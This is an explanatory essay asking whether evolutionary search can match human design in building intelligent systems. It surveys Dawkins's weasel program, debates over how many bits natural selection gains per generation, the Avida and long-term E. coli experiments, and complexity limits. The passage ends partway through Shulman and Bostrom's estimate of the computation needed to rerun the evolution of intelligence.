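# Can evolutionary search match human design in building intelligent systems?

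## What evolutionary search is, and the arguments for and against it

Evolutionary search starts from a set of candidate designs, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and builds the next round from the ones that did best. Natural selection works this way on living things, and over several billion years it produced the human brain. Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers and computer scientists have used the same procedure to develop circuits, antennas, neural networks and programs. In human design, by contrast, a person works out what a system has to do and plans parts that will do it.

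The comparison between evolutionary search and human design matters to research on artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody has ever written an intelligent system by hand, part by part. Some writers conclude from the history of life that blind trial and error can build what human designers, with their limited time and computing power, cannot. Others think the same history shows that evolution is so wasteful that a competent engineer ought to beat it easily.

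### How the search works

Suppose someone who knows nothing about flight wants a paper aeroplane that goes far. She folds twenty sheets at random, throws them all, and keeps the two that travel furthest. She then copies those two, folding a little carelessly, until she has twenty again, and repeats the process. Each round is a generation. The careless folds supply variation. Each copy keeps most of its parent's folds, which is inheritance, and discarding the planes that fall short is selection.

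The distance flown is the fitness function, the test that scores each candidate and so decides what survives. In a computer, somebody has to write this test, which programmers often call the scorer. Nobody sets it in nature, where an organism's score is the number of surviving offspring it leaves. The score is the search's only guidance, so if a tightly crumpled ball of paper travels further than any glider, the experimenter will end up with a ball.

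This process does not depend on biology. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) recounts Richard Dawkins's 1983 argument that selection will appear wherever things replicate, vary and survive unequally. The process gets its power from cumulative selection, in which each improvement stays and later ones add to it.

Evolutionary search's reliance on small improvements is also its main weakness. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves even though a better design exists. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the human appendix as an example. Appendicitis kills people who have no access to surgery, so our ancestors would probably have done better without the organ. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily than a large one, so evolution can't remove it by gradually shrinking it. The appendix remains unless a single mutation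 removes it entirely.

### The weasel example

Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) contains the standard illustration of cumulative selection. The task is to produce a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each character is one of 26 capital letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer trying ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than a millionth of a billionth of them.

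Dawkins's program starts with a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles a target phrase, and repeats the process with that copy. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Dawkins did not publish the number of copies or the error rate, so Elsberry, in *The “Weasel” Saga*, wrote a 34-line version that specified both. It made 250 copies per generation, and each character had a 1 in 27 chance of being redrawn at random. It reached the target in generation 41, after 10,250 strings and a couple of seconds.

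Elsberry also worked out what happens to a single copy. If the parent has C correct characters and μ is the error rate, the average change in the number of correct characters is

μ(28 − C)/27 − 26μC/27

The first term counts wrong characters that errors correct, and the second counts correct characters that errors spoil. The second term dominates near the end of the run. With 27 characters correct, an average copy loses almost one of them, so the typical offspring is worse than its parent. However, about three copies in eight keep all 27, and roughly one copy in 1,900 keeps all 27 and also fixes the last character. With 250 copies per generation, the chance of finishing in each generation is about one in eight. A large population helps because selection can discard the many failures and breed from the rare success. Setting μ to 1 redraws every character, so nothing is inherited and the odds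 return to one in 10^40.

Dawkins' program shows that keeping small gains is different from waiting for luck. But it greatly overstates evolution's ability to design, because the answer was entered into the scorer before the run began. Dawkins warned readers that life, by contrast, has no distant target, and that natural selection only favors what helps now.

The scorer also makes the problem easier in a less obvious way. It gives credit for each correct character regardless of the others, so the search can never get stuck at a local optimum. The parts of real systems depend on one another. If the scorer gave credit only for complete words, the eight letters of METHINKS would have to appear together, and there are about 280 billion eight-character strings. If it gave credit only for the whole phrase, the search would have no partial progress to build on. Even with credit for each character,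 a simpler method needs fewer tests. Changing one position at a time and checking whether the score rises takes at most 728 tests after the first, about a fourteenth of what Elsberry's run needed.

### The case for evolution

Evolutionary search is attractive mainly because nobody has to understand the solution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension", a phrase that *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* also uses. Termites, for example, build mounds with elaborate ventilation without knowing what they are building or why.

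*Leslie E. Orgel* (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013) describes a laboratory example from the chemist's work. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman had put the RNA of a virus, the molecule that carries its genetic information, in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and let it evolve there. Spiegelman and Orgel, with colleagues, then added ethidium bromide, a substance that interferes with the copying. The original molecules could not replicate at a concentration of 60 micromolar. Their evolved descendants multiplied readily at 100 micromolar and had even come to need the substance to copy at their best, a result the experimenters had not sought. The experimenters did not have to work out in advance which changes would confer resistance, and they needed no model of the chemistry, since each molecule was tested in the real reaction.

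Experiments like these inspired what biologists call Orgel's second rule: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." Dunitz and Joyce take it to mean that evolution is a better designer than any intelligent one. Econlib's *efficiently inefficient* treats the rule more modestly, as a warning that if we cannot explain how a feature evolved, we probably lack imagination. The modest reading is easier to defend, because the rule came from people surprised by their own experiments, not from a comparison of evolution and engineers on the same task. Dunitz and Joyce add a corollary from laboratories that now evolve molecules for use, "You get what you select for", which the crumpled ball of paper also illustrates.

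The case for evolutionary search also rests on scale. A flask of bacteria contains billions of organisms, all tested at once, and natural evolution has run for billions of years. Small steps help too, because every intermediate form has to work in its actual surroundings. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006) that this is why evolved systems are robust, whereas designed ones break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. He also called biological evolution the only "existence proof" that an algorithm can produce something more complex than what it started from. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which argues for building algorithms that themselves generate AI, says that evolution is the only route to general intelligence that we know can work, because it already has. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers built more detailed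 arguments on the same fact.

Human designers can hold only a little information in mind at once. Short-term memory holds about four chunks (familiar units, such as words), give or take one, for some 15 to 20 seconds unless a person keeps rehearsing them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. When Chen and Cowan stopped people from rehearsing, the number fell to about three, as *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports. Paper, diagrams and colleagues make up for much of this limit, but they help most when a problem divides into pieces that people can think about separately.

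Clune doubts that intelligence divides so neatly into parts. His incomplete list of building blocks that a hand-made AI might need has more than fifty entries, and a version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. Fifty blocks make 1,225 pairs. The combined systems Clune could cite in 2019 had about six to thirteen blocks. Scientific culture rewards small teams for publishing several papers a year, which does not encourage anyone to attempt combining fifty.

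Careers are also short. An engineer who finished one prototype a month for forty years would test 480 designs, fewer than Elsberry's program scored in its first two generations. Alan Turing made a similar calculation about programming in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He estimated that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would take fifty years to write them, provided they discarded none of their work.

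### The case for designers

In response to that calculation, Turing proposed borrowing from evolution and improving on it. An experimenter would write a simple program resembling a child's mind, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. But Turing expected the experimenter to be much quicker, since "survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages". An experimenter can trace the cause of a failure and think of the sort of change that would fix it, while an organism's lifetime yields very little information about which of its features helped.

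Turing accepted a role for chance but rejected leaving out the experimenter's intelligence when it was available. The same paper recommends a random element in learning machines, because a systematic search may have to cross an enormous region without any solutions before it reaches the first one. A report Turing wrote in 1948 lists "genetical or evolutionary search" beside intellectual and cultural search, according to Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming.

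The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) made a harsher case against evolution in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. He argues that even a useful gene spreads slowly through a population, and that a programmer can do things natural selection cannot. A programmer has foresight, and can make a part that is useless today because another part, planned for tomorrow, will need it. In evolution, a gene that helps only when a second gene is present gains almost no advantage until the second is common, so complex machinery has to accumulate in sequence. A programmer can also change several interdependent parts at once, learn from a single test, and choose which changes to test.

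Human engineers can also borrow, and they routinely take a method from one field and use it in another. Yudkowsky observes that foxes gain nothing when snakes evolve a new venom, while a programmer can post a piece of code on the Internet for everyone. Bacteria do exchange genes across species, but the barrier between animal species is nearly complete.

Bostrom and Sandberg reach a more qualified view by asking why humans have not already evolved a proposed improvement to the body. Sometimes biology lacks the means. Proteins working in water cannot assemble diamond or continuous metal, so no animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, however useful they might be. Sometimes evolution is stuck at a local optimum, which an engineer can escape by reasoning backwards from the goal. Conditions may also have changed since the trait evolved, or we may want something other than survival and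 reproduction. If none of these explanations applies, Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because natural selection has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with advanced ones.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised an objection that still stands after most of these points. Waiting hundreds of rounds for a 3% improvement is absurd for a person, but it may be sensible for a computer if each round takes very little computing. Another reader added that reasoning needs knowledge to work on, and that trial and error may be the best option when knowledge is scarce and hard to get. Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms (evolutionary search on a computer) do reasonably well at adjusting a single shape to meet many criteria, or at writing programs of a few dozen lines, but very badly at anything larger. He made that judgement in 2007, when the changes being tested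 were usually random. The disagreement is partly about the cost of computing, so cheaper computing strengthens the case for evolutionary search, though it doesn't give the search any foresight.

Yudkowsky does not deny the existence proof either. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, he marvels that evolution works at all, because the first designers had to arise without a designer. That explains how design could begin, but it gives people who can already design no reason to go back to evolution.

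Designers also keep control of the result. Jurvetson conceded that we may know exactly how we evolved a system and still not know how it works. The computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved a program that sorted numbers well, but its code was a mystery. Such a system is hard to repair, and its components are hard to reuse elsewhere. For this reason, Jurvetson thought design and evolution were divergent approaches that were difficult to combine. Turing's proposal, in which an experimenter chooses the mutations, suggests that they are closer than Jurvetson thought.

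### Three meanings of "match"

Much of this dispute comes from people using "match" for different achievements. The claim that evolutionary search can match human design may mean only that it can reach the same ability given enough time. It may mean that it can do so with similar resources, counting tests, computing, money and working hours. Or it may mean that it can do so without people supplying the answer through their choice of starting point, permitted changes or scorer.

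The existence proof is that natural selection produced human intelligence without human help. This shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it can do so efficiently, and Clune himself calls the computation it required "unfathomable". Turing and Yudkowsky argue mainly about efficiency, so they can accept the existence proof and still prefer human design. The weasel program reaches its phrase efficiently compared with random guessing, although a person could simply have typed it. The program is not at all independent of human help, because its scorer contains the phrase.

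Improving on one of these measures often means giving up another. Turing's experimenter, for example, reduces the computation the search needs, but does so by adding human help. An apparent success for evolution may therefore depend heavily on the person who wrote the scorer, and an apparent failure may be due to too little computation.

### Gradient descent, a third route

The AI systems in wide use today came from neither blind evolution nor direct design. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Gradient descent is training that calculates, for every one of those numbers, which way to change it to reduce the network's error. In its simplest form the rule is

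new value = old value − step size × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as that number increases. The computer applies the rule to all the numbers at once, then measures the error again and repeats. An evolutionary search would alter the numbers at random and test whether the result was better. Gradient descent obtains the direction of improvement by calculus, from a single version of the network.

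Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), quotes Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the general architecture, the kind of data and the training method, but the mechanisms inside emerge during training. Nobody understands these mechanisms well, so Jurvetson's complaint about evolved systems applies to generative AI too.

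This third route complicates the evidence for evolution. Clune points to a trend in which learned solutions replace hand-made ones. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. This is good evidence against designing every part by hand, but much weaker evidence for evolutionary search, because those vision systems learned by gradient descent. Jurvetson also blurs the distinction between evolutionary search and gradient descent, since he counted the training of neural networks among engineers' imitations of evolution.

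The two processes do have a mathematical kinship. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in the form

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in a system's traits or adjustable numbers, and f is the slope of performance. M rescales the step, b covers other systematic influences, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection on a single trait, M is the amount of variation in the population, and f is how strongly fitness rises with the trait. Without variation, selection cannot change the trait, however steep the slope. In plain gradient descent, M is a fixed step size. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) interprets Russell Lande's standard equation of evolutionary genetics as gradient ascent, which is the same method but moves towards higher fitness. *Correspondence between neuroevolution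 and gradient descent* (2020) proves that evolving a network's numbers by very small mutations is equivalent to a noisy form of gradient descent.

Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not as a hypothesis about the world, and it doesn't imply that evolutionary search and gradient descent need the same amount of computation. Evolutionary search estimates the slope from the scores of many variants, whereas gradient descent calculates it at one point, which saves an enormous amount of computation when there are a billion numbers to adjust. But the calculation requires a slope to exist. A program that either runs or crashes has none, nor does a molecule that a chemist has to make and test. In such cases, evolutionary search can still proceed from the score alone.

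## How fast natural selection can build complex designs

Natural selection makes progress when a useful mutation appears in one organism and that organism's descendants gradually replace the rest of the population. Geneticists call the end of this process fixation.

### One useful mutation

A mutation has a selective advantage of s if its carriers leave, on average, 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of the population. For example, s = 0.03 means 3% more offspring.

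Most useful mutations soon vanish, because their first carriers happen to die early or fail to breed. Let p be the chance that a mutation's line lasts. The line fails only if the line of every offspring fails. If family sizes vary at random around the average (a Poisson distribution), this condition becomes

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s.

A mutation that survives this early danger then spreads steadily. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts near 1/N, where N is the size of the population, and ends near N. It grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation. On a logarithmic scale, it has to cover a distance of 2 ln(N) in steps of about s, so

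time to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations

In a population of 100,000, a 3% advantage therefore gives a new mutation a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 770 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 19,000 years. Both formulas assume that the population mixes freely and stays the same size, and that the advantage never changes. They also show why large populations help. In a population of 100 million, the spread takes about 1,230 generations, only 60% longer, while the mutation arises a thousand times as often.

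If useful mutations had to spread one after another, only about 360 could have spread in the roughly 280,000 generations since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But several can spread at once in a sexual species, because a child can inherit one useful mutation from its mother and another from its father. In an asexual species, the two mutations belong to competing lines, and one line usually displaces the other. Theorists have disagreed since the 1990s about how much difference this makes.

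### The dispute over bits per generation

The dispute is about how much information a population can gain from selection in each generation. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so specifying one DNA base out of four takes two bits.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how fast natural selection accumulates genetic information. He showed that the information gained is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. With the loss he assumed, the rate is about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that about 100 million bits had accumulated since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

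*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden derived in 1995. If couples have n offspring on average, a species cannot gain more than about log₂(n/2) bits of information per generation over the long run, which is one bit for four offspring per couple. All the traits under selection share this total, so any one of them, such as the design of the brain, typically gains a small fraction of a bit. Worden counts only information that shows in organisms' observable traits. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown.

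Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. When two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection removes seven-eighths of the possibilities, which is three bits. For mammals, he estimates roughly one bit per generation for the entire gene pool.

If one bit per generation is the true limit, selection added at most 280,000 bits to our ancestors in the 280,000 generations after the split. That is 35 kilobytes, or about 6,000 words of plain English text. A programmer working at Turing's pace of a thousand binary digits a day would write as many digits in 280 days. This comparison overstates the programmer's output, because some typed digits are redundant or wrong, whereas the count for selection includes only information that has survived.

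Worden draws a similar conclusion about the brain. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit per generation, the total would be 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about two million years, so Worden thinks it added at most a few percent to the brain's design, and that language must have reused abilities primates already had.

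The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, the mixing of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, it gains about √G bits.

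The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. A random genome has G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G bits. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes, which restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the average by a similar amount. Without recombination, the survivors' descendants soon resemble one another, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

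The human genome has about three billion bases, or six billion bits. On MacKay's assumptions, selection could add about 77,000 bits per generation, the square root of the genome's size in bits. Over 280,000 generations, that comes to 2.7 gigabytes, more than three times what the genome can hold. At that rate, selection could set the whole genome in roughly 77,000 generations, so time would hardly limit it.

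MacKay assumes that fitness is additive, so every good bit helps regardless of the others. Worden replies that this assumption is absurd. Whether a protein folds correctly depends on how its components fit together. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is at best a product of the contributions of different genes. In an eye or a brain, one wrong detail can disable the whole organ.

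Worden considers a new organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits being right by chance is about one in a trillion, so he supposes the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At each stage, about one organism in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and its type takes some 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation, not counting time spent waiting for new mutations.

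This example shows how slow a sequence of dependent steps can be, but it assumes that the ten parts must evolve in sequence. If the parts were useful separately, a sexual population could spread them all at the same time, in little more time than one part needs. Worden also claims, incorrectly, that MacKay's rate would let a 40-bit trait evolve within one generation. With a genome of a million bits, MacKay's population gains about 400 good bits in the first generation, but they are scattered across the genome, so any particular set of 40 positions gains less than a fiftieth of a good bit on average.

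MacKay's model also works if contributions are multiplied rather than added. Selection in the model depends only on which organisms rank in the top half, and ranking them by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. There is also evidence for additivity in living populations. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) found that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variation in a trait, and often for nearly all of it, even where the genes themselves interact. However, these are differences between members of an existing species. We can use them to estimate how quickly selection can make a population taller, but we can learn much less from them about how it acquires a new protein. Worden's objection is strongest for machinery whose parts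 are useless until they are combined.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both sides of the dispute. They measure information by how far selection makes the outcome of evolution differ from what chance would produce:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes u, where ψ(u) is the probability of an outcome with selection and φ(u) its probability without. Take the mutation with a 3% advantage. By chance alone, it would become fixed in a population of 100,000 with probability 1 in 100,000, and selection raises this to 6%. The information gained, averaged over success and failure, is

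0.06 log₂(6,000) + 0.94 log₂(0.94) ≈ 0.67 bits

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, reproductive information, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

D can grow by at most kNC bits per generation. N is again the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the organisms reproduce. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is one bit. C is at most the variance in relative fitness divided by ln 2, so selection can add very little to D when all members of the population reproduce about equally well.

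Earlier theorists had put the limit on this gain at roughly C. The new limit is N times higher, but a population can approach it only when selection on each gene is weak. Under the strongest selection, only carriers of the favoured variant reproduce, and the population gains one bit per unit of cost. Under weak selection, most change from one generation to the next is due to chance, and a slight bias is enough to change the final outcome. Hledík and colleagues say the early limits were so strict because they ignored chance.

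For example, with an effective population of 10,000, about right for human ancestors, and a cost of 0.03, they get a limit of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and so had a high cost, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

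| Assumption | Bits per generation | Gain over 280,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | 10 kilobytes |
| Yudkowsky's figure for mammals | 1 | 35 kilobytes |
| Ceiling in the example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 21 megabytes |
| MacKay's model, full human genome | 77,000 at first | The whole genome, 750 megabytes |

MacKay's rate would also exceed the new limit in a population as small as 10,000. The cost in his model is one bit, so the limit would be 20,000 bits per generation, about a quarter of the rate in the table. Still, the one-bit limit is not a general law for sexual species. It fairly describes strong selection on one gene at a time, and Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

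Selection also has to preserve earlier gains, because copying errors keep damaging them. Yudkowsky argued that removing each harmful mutation takes about one death. With one error per hundred million bases copied, he calculated, selection could maintain only about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. But the program he wrote to check the argument did not give the expected result. When another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it, the information that selection could maintain increased with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his calculation.

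Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* derives the same inverse-square relationship. Watkins imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies, and asks how much a friend outside could read from the genome of a single released fly. If u is the mutation rate, an asexual population of size N can carry about log(N)/u bits, while a sexual one can carry about 1/u². The sexual population does this with a very long genome in which selection biases each position only slightly, much as an error-correcting code spreads a message over many unreliable symbols. The model assumes thorough mixing of genes, additive fitness and a population larger than about 1/(4u). At human mutation rates, that is a population of 25 million, far larger than our ancestors had. Hledík and colleagues nevertheless suggest that genome length, or some other factor, is usually more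 limiting than the mutation rate.

### Two tests of step-by-step selection

All these calculations assume that helpful changes are available. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much depends on that assumption. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, with errors, and compete for processing time.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program of 50 instructions, which could copy itself but do nothing else. Mutations could replace, insert or delete instructions, and there were 26 possible instructions. A program that performed a logical operation on pairs of numbers received extra processing time and so reproduced faster. The experimenters rewarded nine operations. The two easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary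 digits and identifies every position where they match. The only logical instruction was "not and", and a program had to use it at least five times, along with other instructions in the right order, to perform EQU.

Of 50 populations that received all nine rewards, 23 evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations. Another 50 populations received a reward for EQU alone, and none of them evolved it, even though each tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the first group. When the reward for one or two of the simpler operations was withheld, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, including at least one under every combination of rewards.

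The results therefore depended on having some useful intermediate steps, but not any particular ones. In the population that the experimenters examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the winning line. The program then had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them would have destroyed the new function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. Eighteen of the 111 changes reduced fitness, two of them by more than half. One of these two came immediately before EQU, and when the experimenters reversed it, EQU disappeared. A search that rejected every harmful change would have missed this sequence of changes.

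Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and their control group supports this. The reply is a good one for biology, because natural environments reward many abilities without anyone arranging it. But an engineer who wants to evolve a particular device has to work out which intermediate steps to reward, and that may take much of the understanding that the search was supposed to replace.

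The experiment also allows a rough comparison with human design. The experimenters wrote their own program for EQU using 19 instructions. The evolved versions needed a median of 28, but they also had to copy themselves, which the handwritten program did not. Across the 50 fully rewarded populations, evolution tested about 27 million programs for each success. People can design EQU more efficiently, but evolution found it without any information about how to build it, once people had supplied the instruction set and the graded rewards.

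Lenski's experiment with real bacteria had no such ladder. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from nearly identical cells. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes six to seven generations. The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, Lenski made this environment as simple as he could to limit the opportunities for new functions.

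One of the twelve E. coli populations began to use citrate somewhere between generations 31,000 and 31,500. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took about 15 years, and that no other population had done it after 30. The experimenters had frozen samples at regular intervals, so they could restart evolution from different dates. Later samples produced citrate users more often than early ones. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) explains that these results imply the ability depended on earlier mutations, which were probably neutral when they appeared, and did not need several mutations to arise at the same moment.

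Citrate use is not intrinsically hard to evolve, despite the long wait. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. The decisive mutation duplicated the gene and put the copy next to a switch that was already on. In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains. The key mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations. The difference between 12 generations and 31,000 came mostly from what the environment selected for, much as in Avida.

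### What more trials and more time cannot buy

The number of designs a search can try grows only in proportion to the number of organisms and generations, while the number of possible designs multiplies with every added part. Suppose 10^30 organisms, about the number of bacteria on Earth, each try a new random DNA sequence in each of 10^12 generations. Their 10^42 trials would be enough to find one specific sequence of about 70 bases, whereas a typical bacterial gene has around a thousand. Doubling the population would increase the length of the sequence they could find by only half a base.

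Real evolution does better because it can accumulate small improvements and reuse old parts. Computer scientists have tried to work out how much these two advantages help. They usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². In exponential time, each added part multiplies the work.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis, Adlam and Nowak, in *The time scale of evolutionary innovation* (2014), asked how long a population takes to discover a DNA sequence with a new function. They assumed that fitness is flat except on the slopes around the target sequences. On many such landscapes, the time is exponential in the length of the sequence, even with many targets and broad slopes. Almost all sequences differ from any given target at about three-quarters of their positions, so a slope that does not extend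 that far is very hard to find by random drift. Running many searches in parallel still takes exponential time unless the number of searches is also exponential.

According to the same paper, the search takes only polynomial time if some process keeps producing new starting sequences that are a few changes from a target. Gene duplication can do this, because the spare copy can change while the original keeps working. The citrate users got their new ability from a duplicated gene, though the copy needed a new switch rather than a new sequence. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* compares evolution to algorithms whose search time rises with problem size, then falls once they move to a different type of solution. This is only an analogy, and it does not guarantee that a better type of solution will be available when a search slows down.

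A population may take too long to reach a local optimum even when a path of beneficial mutations leads there. This differs from the usual worry that evolution will get stuck at a local optimum. In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev describes fitness landscapes with a single peak on which a population that always takes the best available mutation still needs an exponential number of steps. He also considers landscapes in which each gene's contribution depends on at least two others. In the hardest of these, no evolutionary process can reach even a local optimum in polynomial time, provided that a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

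Lenski's bacteria may be in this position. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* describes their fitness peak as "always just out of reach". But a long supply of ever smaller improvements would look much the same. Kaznatcheev's proofs also concern the worst landscapes of a given kind, which may be rare in nature, and a population can become very well adapted without coming near a peak.

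Some psychologists suggest that evolution makes thinking manageable by giving animals specialised mental modules or simple rules of thumb that suit their surroundings. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that no algorithm can reliably find such modules or rules with polynomial resources. The proposal therefore moves the hard work from the animal to evolution without reducing it. Evolution has much less to do if it only has to select general problem-solving abilities, but the animal must then solve the hard problems itself. Because these results cover every algorithm, they give human designers no advantage over evolution.

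Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) identifies problems on which designers do have an advantage. Valiant treats an organism as a rule that turns signals from its surroundings into responses, and assumes one fixed ideal rule. Selection depends only on how well the organism's responses match the ideal on average. A type of rule counts as evolvable if small mutations reliably bring the organism close to the ideal with a polynomial number of organisms, generations and experiences. A rule such as "respond when these three signals are all present" is evolvable if each signal is present half the time, independently of the others.

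Under the same conditions, a rule such as "respond when an odd number of the signals in this group are present" is not evolvable. An organism that uses the wrong group will be right exactly half the time, whether its group differs from the correct one by one signal or by twenty. Selection therefore can't favor organisms whose groups are closer to the correct one, and with 50 signals there are about 10^15 possible groups. An engineer with a record of the individual cases can treat each one as an equation and solve for the group by ordinary algebra. About 60 random cases are almost always enough if all the recorded answers are correct.

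## What it would cost to rerun the evolution of intelligence on computers

Natural evolution tests a brain through the animal's life, so the test needs no extra computation. A computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate each brain to score it, and scoring usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search. Several writers have estimated the total computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or FLOPS (operations per second). Their main estimates lie between 10^40 and 10^52 FLOP. The largest AI training run on record in 2026 took about 10^27 FLOP.

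### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked whether engineers could soon produce human-level intelligence just by running an evolutionary search on fast enough computers. They define a human-level system as one that matches or exceeds people in virtually every domain.

They leave out most of the history of life and start with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. An engineer has electricity and does not need to evolve the chemistry cells use to obtain energy. Starting this late also removes nearly all organisms from the count, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects.

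Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed by counting neurons rather than animals, because a bee's brain takes far more computation to simulate than a gnat's. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while many smaller insects have only a few thousand. They deliberately err on the high side by assuming that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover birds, mammals, reptiles and tiny marine crustaceans gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

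The next step is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Finally, they compress a billion years of evolution into a single year of computing, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life:

FLOPS needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed |
|---|---|---|
| High-level models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
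| Very simple model | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which is electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Models that divide each neuron into many compartments | 1 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. Their inputs support the upper figure but not the lower one. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take only 0.001 FLOPS, or one operation every 17 minutes. The least demanding model they mention needs about a thousand times more, so the low end should be 10^34.

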